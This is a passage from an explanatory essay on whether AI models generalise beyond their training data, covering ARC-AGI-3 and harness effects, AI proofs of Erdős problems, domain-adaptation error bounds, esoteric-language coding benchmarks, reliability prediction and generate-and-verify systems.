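ARC-AGI-3, which the Foundation released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with simple games on a 64-by-64 grid. The player gets no instructions and has to find out what the controls do and how to win. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. The designers avoided letters, numbers and familiar pictures, and tried not to imitate existing video games.

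They also checked that the games differed from one another. If a single program could solve two games and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined, they treated the games as probably too similar. This is a sensible check for repetition within the test, but it can't show whether a developer has trained a model on similar games.

The scoring rewards players who learn quickly. If a person needs $h$ actions to finish a level and the model needs $a$, the model's score for that level is

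$$\min\left(1,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

A model that takes 100 actions where a person takes ten therefore scores 1%. At launch, people could solve every game, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.37%. Slow play could explain some of that gap, but models also failed outright. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports a test with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game, using a program that people had built for it, and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

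A harness is a program that connects a model to a test. In ARC-AGI-3, it sends the model each new picture of the game and returns the model's move. It also determines what the model retains between moves. ARC Prize's standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. Its Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's developer offers to customers. For OpenAI's models, these features keep the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condense long histories instead of cutting them off.

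The table gives scores in per cent. The launch score comes from The Decoder's March report. The others come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, newsletter writer Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, and The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Model | Standard harness | Reasoning kept between moves |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, best at launch, March 2026 | 0.37 | – |
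| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 | 38.3 |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | 30.2 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7 | 99.9 |

Scores in the standard column rose from 0.37% to 62.7% over time. ARC Prize published the 62.7% and 99.9% scores for the same model on the same day, so the difference between them is not a gain over time. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that some news coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which combines the effects of a better model and a more helpful harness. Sol's 38.3% comes from OpenAI's own test, so it may not be strictly comparable with Astra's 99.9%.

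The baseline may have changed too. The Decoder reported in March that $h$ came from the second-best of ten first-time players, while ARC Prize's September page bases it on the median player who finished the level. An easier baseline could perhaps double a score, but it couldn't raise one from 0.37% to 62.7%.

Astra scored much higher when the harness kept its reasoning between moves. It reached 96.7% even at the lowest reasoning setting, compared with 62.7% at the highest setting in the standard harness. Much of its failure in the standard harness therefore came from losing track of earlier work rather than from being unable to work out the games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a similar result for a game in which no leading model had got past the first of six levels in the official harness. GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six when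 it could keep its reasoning.

Chollet considers such settings fair if a developer offers them to every customer and didn't make them for the test. Allowing them seems reasonable, since the people whose results set the baseline also remembered their thinking from one move to the next. But Chollet rejects harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark.

Astra's notes are good evidence that it worked out how the games behave, which looks like understanding in the functional sense. In one game, it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", a plan for moving two mechanisms that it identified by their colour numbers. ARC Prize also tested it in a harness where it could run code. There, it wrote a program to find its way through a maze with guards, added rules for combat and moving patrols, and wrote another program to compare its predictions with what happened.

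ARC Prize had expected AI to need more actions than people even when it solved a game. With its reasoning kept, Astra used fewer actions than the median player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize calls this meaningful progress towards generalisation but doesn't claim that Astra has human-level general intelligence, since the games have fixed rules and clear goals. It is also unclear how unfamiliar the games still were by September, because a preview had come out in July 2025 and a developer could generate similar games in bulk, as ARC Prize suspects developers did with the earlier puzzles. OpenAI doesn't publish Astra's training data, so outsiders can't check.

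### Mathematical problems with unpublished answers

Mathematics allows a harder test, because people have been writing new problems for centuries and some are still too hard for experts. FrontierMath is a collection of difficult problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The best score on its hardest level, Tier 4, was about 5% in July 2025. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026.

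The two scores come from different sets of problems. In June 2026, Epoch released a corrected version that fixed 135 problems across all levels and removed twelve (Digital Applied, 2026). Because of the errors, some correct answers seem to have been marked wrong, so the early scores were probably too low. But corrections can't explain most of the rise, because scores also rose on the corrected set alone. GPT-5.5 scored about 75% on it and Claude Fable 5 scored 88% (The Decoder, *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*), and Astra later scored 97.6%.

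First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, used problems from its contributors' own research. The contributors had solved these problems but never posted the solutions online. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) describes the project's second round, in which expert referees judged proofs by four AI systems. Seven of the ten problems received at least one proof that was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. Computing costs ranged from tens to hundreds of dollars per problem.

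Recall of the solutions can't explain these results. But mathematicians had already solved every problem, usually with methods from the literature, and the First Proof solutions were short. The problems could therefore be new to a model trained on much of that literature without being very different from what it was trained on.

### Open problems posed or studied by Erdős

An open problem has no known solution for a model to learn. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems, and Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester lists them on a website. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom tested five models on 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. Bloom chose them for their interest and difficulty, and included only those for which a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

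Each model got one attempt at each conjecture, limited to $300 and 72 hours. It had no internet access but could consult 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier. It had to prove or disprove the conjecture in a formal language that a program could check. A model with the right idea could still fail to write it in that form, so the scores may understate the models' mathematical ability.

GPT-6 Astra settled 2 of the 68, and the other four models settled none. Astra disproved a third conjecture in the same run, but Adamczewski and Bloom didn't count it because it cost $405. They made further attempts with larger budgets and different settings. Across all attempts, Astra settled 5 of the 68 at a total cost of more than $220,000. Adamczewski and Bloom ran 172 complete attempts on 56 of the other conjectures without success. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) concluded that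 breakthroughs by AI at this level were "real but still fairly uncommon".

That description was soon out of date. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) reports that OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems on 6 October, and describes even firm sceptics as shocked. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's results page, lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October, many of them through that release. None of the models that Epoch had tested could have learned these solutions from their training data, which ended in June at the latest. The 17 cannot be compared with Astra's score of 2, because they include solutions from anyone, by any method and at any cost.

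One of the five conjectures that Astra settled dates from 1931. It concerns sets of $n$ positive whole numbers in which every selection of numbers has a different total. The sets {1, 2, 4, 8} and {3, 5, 6, 7} both have this property, but the second has a smaller largest number. Erdős conjectured that the largest number is always at least some fixed fraction of $2^n$. The best earlier construction had a largest number of about $0.22 \times 2^n$. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that the fraction can be made as small as one likes.

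In a second case, Erdős and his colleagues had suspected that a certain kind of infinite network existed, and Astra proved that it need not exist. Earlier in the year, another OpenAI model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture about points on a plane, which mathematicians generally believed was true. The errors in decoding ciphers showed that a model can give a common answer instead of the right one. In the three mathematical cases, the answer favoured in the literature was wrong, but the models still found the right one. They may also have been biased towards the wrong answer and overcome this through long search, especially since Astra could check its proofs as it worked.

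### New proofs from known techniques

A new proof doesn't have to contain a new idea. Astra's proof of the 1962 Erdős–Sós conjecture is a good example. A graph is a set of points with edges joining some pairs, and a tree is a connected graph without loops. The conjecture is that, for $k \le n$, a graph with $n$ points and more than $\tfrac{k-2}{2}\,n$ edges contains every tree with $k$ points. For $k = 3$, six points can have three edges that don't touch, but any four edges must include a path through three points.

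Astra's proof considers every way of putting the points in order and counts how often the first point shares an edge with a later one. If the graph has $m$ edges, the total is $2m(n-1)!$, because either end of an edge can come first and the remaining $n-1$ points can follow in any order. If the graph doesn't contain a particular tree with $k$ points, a step-by-step argument shows that the total is at most $(k-2)\,n!$. Therefore

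$$2m(n-1)! \le (k-2)\,n! \quad\Rightarrow\quad m \le \frac{k-2}{2}\,n$$

A graph with more edges must therefore contain the tree. Counting the same thing in two ways is a standard technique, but in more than sixty years nobody had found this way to use it. Bloom calls the proof surprisingly short and elegant. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that even famous problems may be solved by a small change to existing methods, and that experts may need time to tell a new idea from a repackaged one.

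Bloom had earlier criticised the use of Erdős problems as a measure of AI progress. Many of those AI solved were obscure, and the solutions were straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. Some of the problems had already been solved. In Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, two young enthusiasts recall announcing an AI solution to problem 333 on Christmas morning and learning a few hours later that Erdős had settled it himself in a 1977 paper. When a team led by Google DeepMind went through 700 supposedly open conjectures, it solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more.

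But Bloom makes an exception for three famous problems, including the unit distance conjecture, and calls AI's solutions to them a watershed. The unit distance result used tools from algebraic number theory, a distant field that nobody had successfully applied to the problem before. The mathematician Tim Gowers wrote that if a human had written the paper, he would have recommended without hesitation that a leading journal accept it.

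Mathematicians also build most proofs from known techniques, so a model's use of them isn't evidence that it lacks understanding. To connect a problem with a method from another field, a model needs some grasp of why the method works, or a very long search with a reliable way to reject failures. The published proofs don't show which it used. Astra's four successful attempts at one conjecture produced three distinct arguments, which is hard to explain as recall of a single stored proof.

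The number of failures matters too. Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, warns that companies announce successes but not failures, and often don't disclose how many attempts they made or how much people helped. When OpenAI announced ten mathematical advances in August, its researcher Noam Brown acknowledged that the company had tried other major problems without success, but eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* notes that OpenAI didn't say how many. A low success rate would make the model much less dependable than the announcements suggest, although a new proof still wouldn't be recall.

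Familiarity may also explain where the successes occur. Most Erdős problems belong to number theory, combinatorics (the study of counting and arrangement) and graph theory, which have been more accessible to language models than other fields. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that reasoning models can automate work in fields where they already have enough knowledge and can get exact feedback. Mathematics with machine-checked proofs meets both conditions unusually well. This account fits the games less well, because they require little specialised knowledge.

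*From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes an experiment proposed by the mathematician Peter Sarnak. A program would have to prove or disprove the Ramanujan conjecture from its elementary statement, without outside data or theory. Srinivasa Ramanujan posed the conjecture in 1916, and the proof that Pierre Deligne completed in the 1970s relied on theory that mathematicians had developed since then. If a program succeeded, known techniques could hardly explain its success. But today's leading models have almost certainly learned that theory from their training text, so a fair test would need a model trained without it.

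## Predicting reliability in domains not yet tested

A model that settles an old conjecture in graph theory may still make mistakes on an unusual tax return. Anyone considering a model for a new kind of work therefore needs to estimate in advance how often it will be right. If models succeed mainly on tasks that resemble their training data, the degree of resemblance should be a good predictor of reliability. Other possible predictors include the model's scores on other tests, the length of the task and how hard people find it.

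### A limit on error in a new domain

Learning theory has a formula for this problem. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, considered rules that sort items into two classes, such as spam and ordinary email. A developer trains a spam filter $h$ on one group of users' email (the source, $S$) and then uses it on a new user's email (the target, $T$). Apart from a term for sampling error, the filter's error rate on the new email has this upper limit:

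$$\varepsilon_T(h) \;\le\; \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d(S,T) + \lambda$$

- $\varepsilon_S(h)$ is the filter's error rate on the old email.
- $\tfrac{1}{2}d(S,T)$ is half the distance between the two kinds of email. To find it, take any two filters that the program could have learned and compare how often they disagree on the old email with how often they disagree on the new. The largest difference for any pair is $\tfrac{1}{2}d$.
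- $\lambda$ is the error of the best single filter for both kinds of email, adding its error rate on the old to its error rate on the new.

Suppose the filter gets 3% of the old email wrong, the rate at which any two filters disagree differs by at most 10 points between the old and new email, and some filter would get only 2% wrong on each. The first filter's error rate on the new email is then at most 3 + 10 + (2 + 2) = 17%.

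The proof takes three steps. Call the best single filter $h^*$, and write $\varepsilon(h,h^*)$ for how often $h$ and $h^*$ disagree. Whenever $h$ is wrong, either $h^*$ is wrong too or the two disagree, so

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_T(h^*) + \varepsilon_T(h,h^*)$$

The two filters disagree on at most $\varepsilon_S(h,h^*) + \tfrac{1}{2}d$ of the new email, by the definition of the distance. They can disagree on an old email only if one of them is wrong, so $\varepsilon_S(h,h^*) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \varepsilon_S(h^*)$. Adding these up gives the formula, because $\varepsilon_S(h^*) + \varepsilon_T(h^*)$ is $\lambda$.

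The last two terms separate two reasons why a model might fail on a new task. For example, the answer to "Is 27 + 36 = 63?" is yes in base 10 and no in base 9. If the question doesn't state the base, any rule that is right in one base is wrong in the other, so $\lambda$ is large and no amount of training on base 10 will help. Stating the base lets one rule handle both, and $\lambda$ can then be zero.

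The distance term accounts for proxies. In Mitchell's example, associating sports cars with speed gives the same answer as the rule about passing in every ordinary sentence and a different answer in every swapped one. Half the distance is therefore 1, and the formula allows an error rate of 100%, even for a solver that learned the correct rule. So a large distance means only that we can't tell from success on the old items which rule the solver learned.

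The DataAlchemy theorem has the same weakness, and its distance counts every difference between two sets of items. Ben-David and colleagues count only differences that could make two available rules disagree more often on one set than on the other, so their distance is never larger than DataAlchemy's. A researcher can also estimate their distance without knowing any right answers, by training a classifier to tell old items from new ones. The harder it is to tell them apart, the smaller the distance.

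But the formula gives no usable number for a large language model. Estimating the distance requires a sample of the training data, which most leading developers keep secret. Calculating $\lambda$ requires correct answers from the new domain, and anyone with enough of those could simply test the model. The theorem also covers only two-way classification, whereas language models write open-ended answers.

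Open training data would not solve the problem, because the formula depends on how many different rules a program could learn. With $m$ unlabelled examples from each domain, the sampling term is

$$4\sqrt{\frac{2v\log(2m) + \log(2/\delta)}{m}}$$

where $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the limit fails, and $v$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of items that the available rules can label in every possible way. If $v$ is a billion, which is plausible for a network with many billions of parameters, this term falls below 0.1 only with about 100 trillion examples from each domain. A network that flexible could also learn to separate old text from new by trivial features such as dates or layout. The distance would then be close to its maximum, and the limit would be 100% or more.

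Researchers have to measure by experiment how much familiarity matters. Comparing word frequencies worked for small models with open training text. The leading models' training text is not open, so the best available method is to give them the same task in more and less common forms.

### The same programs in rare languages

Programming is well suited to this because many languages can express the same procedure. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) contains 80 short problems, from adding two numbers to finding the longest increasing subsequence of a list. The best models solved all 80 in Python and JavaScript. The researchers then asked for the same programs in five esoteric languages, which people invented as jokes or puzzles and hardly anyone uses. GitHub, the main website for sharing code, has 684,596 projects tagged as Python, 2,028 as Brainfuck and 11 as Shakespeare, whose programs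 look like plays.

With the language's documentation in the prompt, the five models solved between 0% and 6.2% of the problems, depending on the language. Adding three solved examples raised the average by only 0.8 percentage points. The best result with any prompting method was 11.2%, which GPT-5.4 achieved in Befunge-98 when it could revise its programs up to five times after seeing what they did.

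These languages are also hard by design, so the drop from 100% to 11.2% doesn't measure unfamiliarity alone. An experienced Python programmer would make many mistakes in Brainfuck too. It has eight commands, which move along a row of memory cells and change their numbers one step at a time. To add two neighbouring cells, a programmer writes `[->+<]`, which means "while this cell is above zero, subtract one, move right, add one and move back". Starting from 3 and 4, this leaves 0 and 7. The program reads the number 12 as the two characters "1" and "2", so it also has to convert digits into a number and back again.

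*Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) tested coding agents, which are models connected to tools for editing files and running code, on the same problems. The agents could test their work any number of times and submit three answers per problem. They used only four of the languages because Unlambda programs ran too slowly. Both studies tested GPT-5.4. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

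| Language | GitHub projects | GPT-5.4, best prompting method | GPT-5.4 as an agent | Average of six agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2 | 98.8 | 35.0 |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0 | 100 | 83.6 |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2 | 100 | 47.5 |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5 | 100 | 48.1 |

Sharma and Chopra had interpreted the low scores, which hardly changed when each model got eight attempts, as a real limit on what the models could do. The agent results show that the limit came from how the models worked on the problems. In an earlier test on the EsoLang-Bench website, access to an interpreter, the program that runs the code, had roughly doubled accuracy, though the best score was still only 13.8%.

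Among these languages, the number of public projects is a poor predictor of success. Brainfuck has 16 times as many as Whitespace, yet the six agents did far worse in it. The number of projects also doesn't fully explain the errors GPT-5.4 made without tools. Most of its programs in Brainfuck and Befunge-98 were valid, though their logic was often wrong. Most of its programs in Whitespace, Unlambda and Shakespeare were invalid, even though Whitespace has more projects than Befunge-98. The agents may have done so well in Whitespace partly because they could find and correct syntax errors by running their code.

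GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 often wrote Python programs that generated Brainfuck and Befunge-98 code instead of writing it directly, a technique called metaprogramming. In one case, Opus wrote a 1,884-byte Brainfuck program directly, and it failed. Opus then wrote a Python program that generated a 24,500-byte Brainfuck program, which passed every test. In Python, it could name each memory cell and reuse working arithmetic code instead of tracking positions in a long string of symbols.

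When Sharma and colleagues forbade this method, Opus's score on Brainfuck fell from 64 problems to 27, and GPT-5.4's fell from 79 to 29. Generators written in JavaScript worked nearly as well as those in Python. With Rust, GPT-5.4 again solved 79 problems and Opus solved 55. So the models needed a language they knew well, as GPT-4 did when it wrote code to solve analogies in shuffled alphabets.

Both models still had to know what each Brainfuck command does, or their generators would have produced nonsense. In the functional sense, they had a usable model of the language but could not apply it reliably by hand. Without a generator, they still solved 27 and 29 problems, far more than the 5 that GPT-5.4 had solved with prompting alone, which suggests that testing code without a limit also helped.

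Access to tools did not help every agent. Kimi K2.5 averaged 11.3% across the four languages and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 24.7%. To find out what the weaker agents lacked, the researchers gave three of them written advice based on Opus's method, but this hardly changed their scores. They then provided ready-made Python functions for building programs. These functions contained no solutions to the test problems. On Brainfuck, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 12 problems to 64 and GPT-5.4 mini from 5 to 53, but Haiku rose only from 4 to 7.

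Similarity to training data is harder to use as a predictor when a system has tools. A Brainfuck problem is far from the training data for a model that has to write the answer directly, but close to it for one that can turn the problem into Python. An estimate of reliability therefore has to account for the tools a system has and whether it can use them.

### General ability

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, which might mean that a single general ability explains most scores. Factor analysis tests this by looking for a few hidden quantities that could account for the correlations. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) describes two such studies of language models. One found a single general factor, while the other found three, roughly reasoning, comprehension and language modelling.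 Zhou and colleagues think the studies disagree mainly because they used different sets of models. If so, the factors would be an unstable basis for predicting how the next model will do.

The six coding agents provide a small test of the idea. Their average scores in the esoteric languages correlate at 0.86 with their scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests command-line work. The correlation is 0.71 with SWE-bench Verified, which tests repairs to Python projects, and 0.42 with LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. Six agents are too few to make these figures precise, but general ability seems to predict performance in the esoteric languages to some extent.

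A LiveCodeBench score can be badly misleading in a single case. Kimi scored 83.9% and GPT-5.4 scored 84.1%, so a buyer would have expected them to be about equally good. But in esoteric programming languages, GPT-5.4 averaged 99.7% and Kimi 11.3%. Terminal-Bench may have been the better predictor because it also rewards an agent for trying things out and recovering from errors.

Zhou and colleagues found that, in the 15 models they tested, knowledge depended mostly on a model's size, while training a model to reason step by step improved logic and mathematics even in fairly small models. A small reasoning model can therefore do better than a large older one on logic but worse on facts, so no single ranking predicts both.

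### Difficulty and length

People usually expect a model to fail on the problems they find hard themselves. Before testing any model, Sharma and Chopra had experts sort their 80 problems into four levels of difficulty. In Python, the levels made no difference, because the best models solved everything. In the esoteric languages, models without tools solved almost nothing above the easiest level. GPT-5.4 solved 9 of the 20 easiest problems in Befunge-98 and none of the other 60. Neither difficulty nor unfamiliarity alone would have predicted these results, because models could solve hard problems in a familiar language and some easy ones in an unfamiliar language.

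Longer tasks also give a model more chances to go wrong. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, expresses this as a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. A 50% success rate is too low for most uses, so the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time is often more relevant. If the risk of a fatal error is the same in every minute of work and the 50% horizon is $H$, the chance of completing a task of length $t$ is

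$$P(t) = 0.5^{\,t/H}$$

For $H$ = 60 minutes, the success rate is 80% on tasks of about 19 minutes and reaches 99% only on tasks of less than a minute. The actual gap between these task lengths may be wider or narrower, because real models can recover from errors and some tasks of a given length are much harder than others. A gap much wider than this formula gives would suggest that something other than length, such as unfamiliarity, causes many of the failures.

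The Brainfuck programs show another problem with length. Opus's successful answer was 13 times as long as its failed one, but a short Python program generated it. The number of steps a model has to get right depends on its method, so the time a person would take on the task may be a poor measure of that number.

### Whether a computer can check the answers

Developers train reasoning models largely on problems with checkable answers, so the models may be most reliable where a computer can grade the work. The gains in mathematics and logic that Zhou and colleagues found fit this prediction. But the models also improved at picking out relevant information and at questions about what other people believe, both of which are harder to grade automatically. This suggests that some of the benefit extends beyond the kinds of problem used in training, though the evidence is weak because there were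 only about 300 questions about other people's beliefs.

Checkable answers also don't guarantee reliability. Every esoteric language has an interpreter, so a developer could train a model on millions of Brainfuck problems and reward the programs that work. Sharma and Chopra think no developer would do this, because the languages have no commercial value. If they are right, being able to check answers during training predicts success only where someone had a reason to do so. The strong agents' results show that a checker can also help a model while it works on a problem it was never trained for.

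### Predicting single answers from their demands

We can't tell from an average score, such as 80% on a benchmark, which questions a model will get wrong. Zhou and colleagues tried to predict whether a model would answer individual questions correctly by comparing what each question demands with what the model can do.

"General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power" introduces 18 scales for demands such as logical reasoning, knowledge of social science and the amount of material in a question. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more. A language model used the scales to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. It also rated how hard each answer would be to guess, since multiple-choice questions can be answered correctly by luck.

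A tested model receives an ability score on each scale, roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. Suppose a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question has demand levels of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail, because the demand on the second scale is 4 and its ability there is only 2. Comparing averages would have led to a prediction of success, because the model's average ability is well above the question's average demand.

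For the actual predictions, the researchers trained a statistical program for each model on the ratings and on the model's right and wrong answers. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen question the model got right receives a higher predicted chance of success than one it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5, and so does giving every question the model's average score. The demand ratings did much better than that:

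| Questions to predict | AUROC | Average calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| From tasks the program had trained on | 0.84 | 0.01 |
| From new tasks | 0.81 | 0.02 |
| From entirely new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.04 |

Calibration error measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the actual success rates. With an error of 0.02, questions with a predicted success rate of 70% would typically be answered correctly between about 68% and 72% of the time. Such forecasts can be used to estimate how many answers in a large batch will be right, but often not to identify the wrong ones.

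The researchers also fine-tuned a language model to predict success from the text of a question. It did as well as the demand ratings on familiar tasks (0.84) but less well on new ones (0.79), and much worse on new benchmarks. The text probably contains many features that correlate with success only within particular tasks, so this predictor relied on proxies too. The demand ratings also became less accurate on new benchmarks, where their AUROC fell by 0.05 to 0.11 for the reasoning models and by 0.01 to 0.06 for the others. The researchers attribute this to gaps in the training questions, including a shortage of very hard ones. The strongest model in these tests was OpenAI's o1, so the figures may not apply to current models, for which most of the questions would be easy.

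One of the 18 scales, atypicality, rates how unusual a question is. The researchers included it because a model may have memorised a common question. Similarity to training data is therefore only one of many demands the method considers. A language model rates atypicality by judging how unusual a question looks, without measuring anything in the training text, so readers can't tell from the method's overall accuracy how much actual similarity contributes.

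The choice of scales is open to dispute. The *ADELE technical blog*, from the same team, argues that researchers should define a moderate number of basic capabilities in advance instead of discovering them through factor analysis, on the assumption that all cognitive tasks draw on a common set. Such scales are easier to interpret and don't change with each new set of models. But people designed them partly with human abilities in mind, and a model may fail for reasons that no human scale describes. The low scores on new benchmarks could result from missing scales as well as from missing questions.

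### Scores that change from year to year

Even a familiar task moves away from the training data as the world changes. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, trained small models of 411 million parameters on web text from single years between 2013 and 2025. They then measured each model's loss, its error in predicting words, on text from every year. Some years are harder to predict than others, so they subtracted the loss of a model trained on the test year itself:

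$$\Delta L(s,t) = L(s,t) - L(t,t)$$

Here $L(s,t)$ is the loss on text from year $t$ for a model trained on year $s$. The extra loss grew steadily as the gap between the two years widened. It was larger when a model trained on older text predicted newer text than in the reverse direction. This matters because people use models on text written after the training data. Part of the change came from how the pages were collected rather than from the web itself, because the organisation that gathers them greatly widened its coverage in 2017.

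Results for finished models on actual tasks were less simple. On material from later years, two versions of GPT-5.6 were worse at predicting which papers a scientific text cites but better at answering questions about news. The news articles ran only up to 2020, so they were probably all older than the models' newest training text, and later articles were not necessarily less similar to the training data. Date is therefore only a rough measure of similarity, and the task may also become easier or harder from year to year.

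Recent results were the best guide to the next ones, whichever way the scores moved. Thomas and colleagues tested 19 open models on 12 sets of dated questions and tried to predict each year's score from earlier years. Using only the latest year's score gave errors about a third smaller than averaging all the earlier years, as an ordinary benchmark score does. Forecasting from the trend also roughly halved how often a user would pick a model more than two points worse than the best available.

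This is useful to someone who already uses a model for a task and can keep testing it. It helps less with a new kind of work, because each set had the same kind of questions every year.

### What people expect a model to get right

Most users have no demand profile or forecast. They try a model on a few questions and judge from the answers what else it can do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 19,000 such judgments across 79 tasks. People who had seen a model get a question right or wrong estimated whether it would succeed on another. Their judgments were consistent enough for a program to predict, but the models often failed where people expected them to succeed.

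The researchers found that when mistakes have serious consequences, a more capable model such as GPT-4 can do worse than a weaker one on the questions people choose to give it. In a made-up example, a weak model can do 40 of 100 tasks, but its failures are so obvious that a careful user trusts it with only 20, and it gets 19 right, or 95%. A stronger model can do 80 of the 100. Its successes on hard tasks persuade the user to trust it with 70, and it gets 60 right, or 86%, making ten mistakes compared with the weaker model's one.

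These expectations are reasonable when the solver is a person. Someone who can solve a difficult integral can almost always add a column of numbers, because people learn addition first and need it for integration. A language model can learn the two separately and from different amounts of text, so its success on the integral is much weaker evidence that it can do the addition. Zhou and colleagues cite other studies in which people predicted GPT-4's successes only slightly better than chance, and in which longer explanations made users more confident whether or not the answer was correct. They suggest that showing users a model's ability on each scale could improve their predictions. Repeating the experiment by Vafa and colleagues could test this.

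## Useful work with and without a way to check it

A system that lacks understanding is much more useful when users can catch its wrong answers. Users who can't predict which answers will be right may still be able to check them afterwards. A programmer can run code against tests, so a failed attempt wastes only the time it took. Someone who asks for a business plan usually has no such test, so a well-written mistake may go unnoticed.

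### Proposing many answers and keeping the good ones

The card game Set has 81 cards, each with four features that take one of three values. Three cards form a set if, on every feature, they are all alike or all different. Players can lay out at most 20 cards without a set among them. With eight features there would be 6,561 cards, and nobody knows the maximum. The largest known collection had 496 cards until FunSearch, a system from Google DeepMind, found one with 512. Romera-Paredes and colleagues described it in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2024). It works in a loop:

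1. A person writes a program that goes through the cards in order and keeps each one that doesn't complete a set. A short function decides the order by giving every card a score.
2. The system puts a few of the best functions so far into a prompt, and a language model writes a new one.
3. An evaluator runs the new function and counts how many cards the program keeps. It throws out code that crashes or takes too long.
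4. The system stores the working functions with their scores and draws on the best of them for the next prompt.

The language model doesn't need to understand why a function works, because a person wrote the program that contains the rule about sets. But its guesses have to be far better than random changes to the code, which would rarely run. The evaluator also returns a count instead of a yes or no, so the loop can build on small improvements.

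AlphaEvolve, a later Google DeepMind system, applies the same idea to longer programs. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares it to natural selection, with a language model "mutating" the better programs and an evaluator, usually supplied by the user, measuring their fitness. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), only correct programs with high scores go back into the store. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 grids of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, one fewer than a well-known method from 1969 needs.

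The loop doesn't depend on one company's models. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open version that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine problems. But writing the evaluator can take much more work than running the loop. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards led to valid solutions. Much of the understanding in such a system comes from the people who define a good answer.

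### Plans with an outside verifier

Subbarao Kambhampati, whose group tested models on disguised Blocksworld problems, has argued for a similar division of labour in planning. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) proposes that a language model suggest plans and a separate program check them. In Blocksworld, the checker would simulate each move. If a plan picks up block B while block A is on top of it, the checker reports the fault and the model tries again.

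The checker has to be sound, meaning it never accepts a plan that fails. The combined system then never outputs a bad plan, however unreliable the model is, although it may not find a plan at all. Kambhampati also argues that the combination can handle a wider range of problems than traditional planning programs, because the model can supply rough knowledge that nobody has written down formally.

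*Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) adds a reason to use a program rather than a person as the checker. A person who knows the answer and keeps giving hints may be doing the planning. Kambhampati's claim that language models can't plan by themselves now looks weak, since o1-preview solved nearly all ordinary Blocksworld problems later that year. But even a model that fails on only 2% of problems benefits from a checker.

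### How good the checker has to be

Suppose each attempt has a probability $p$ of being right, attempts are independent, and the checker is perfect. The chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p$ = 5% and 60 attempts, this is $1 - 0.95^{60} \approx 95\%$, so a system can succeed nearly every time even though its model is wrong 19 times out of 20. If $p$ falls to 0.5%, as it may on problems unlike the training data, 60 attempts succeed only 26% of the time, and reaching 95% takes about 600 attempts.

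Independence between attempts is a strong assumption. A 5% success rate could instead mean that the model always solves one problem in twenty and never solves the rest, so 60 attempts would solve no more problems than a single attempt. Real models are somewhere in between. For example, repeated attempts raised GPT-6 Astra's total on open Erdős problems from 2 to 5, but left most of the 68 unsolved.

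Most checkers also make mistakes. If a checker accepts every right answer and a share $f$ of wrong ones, the proportion of accepted answers that are right is

$$\frac{p}{p + f(1-p)}$$

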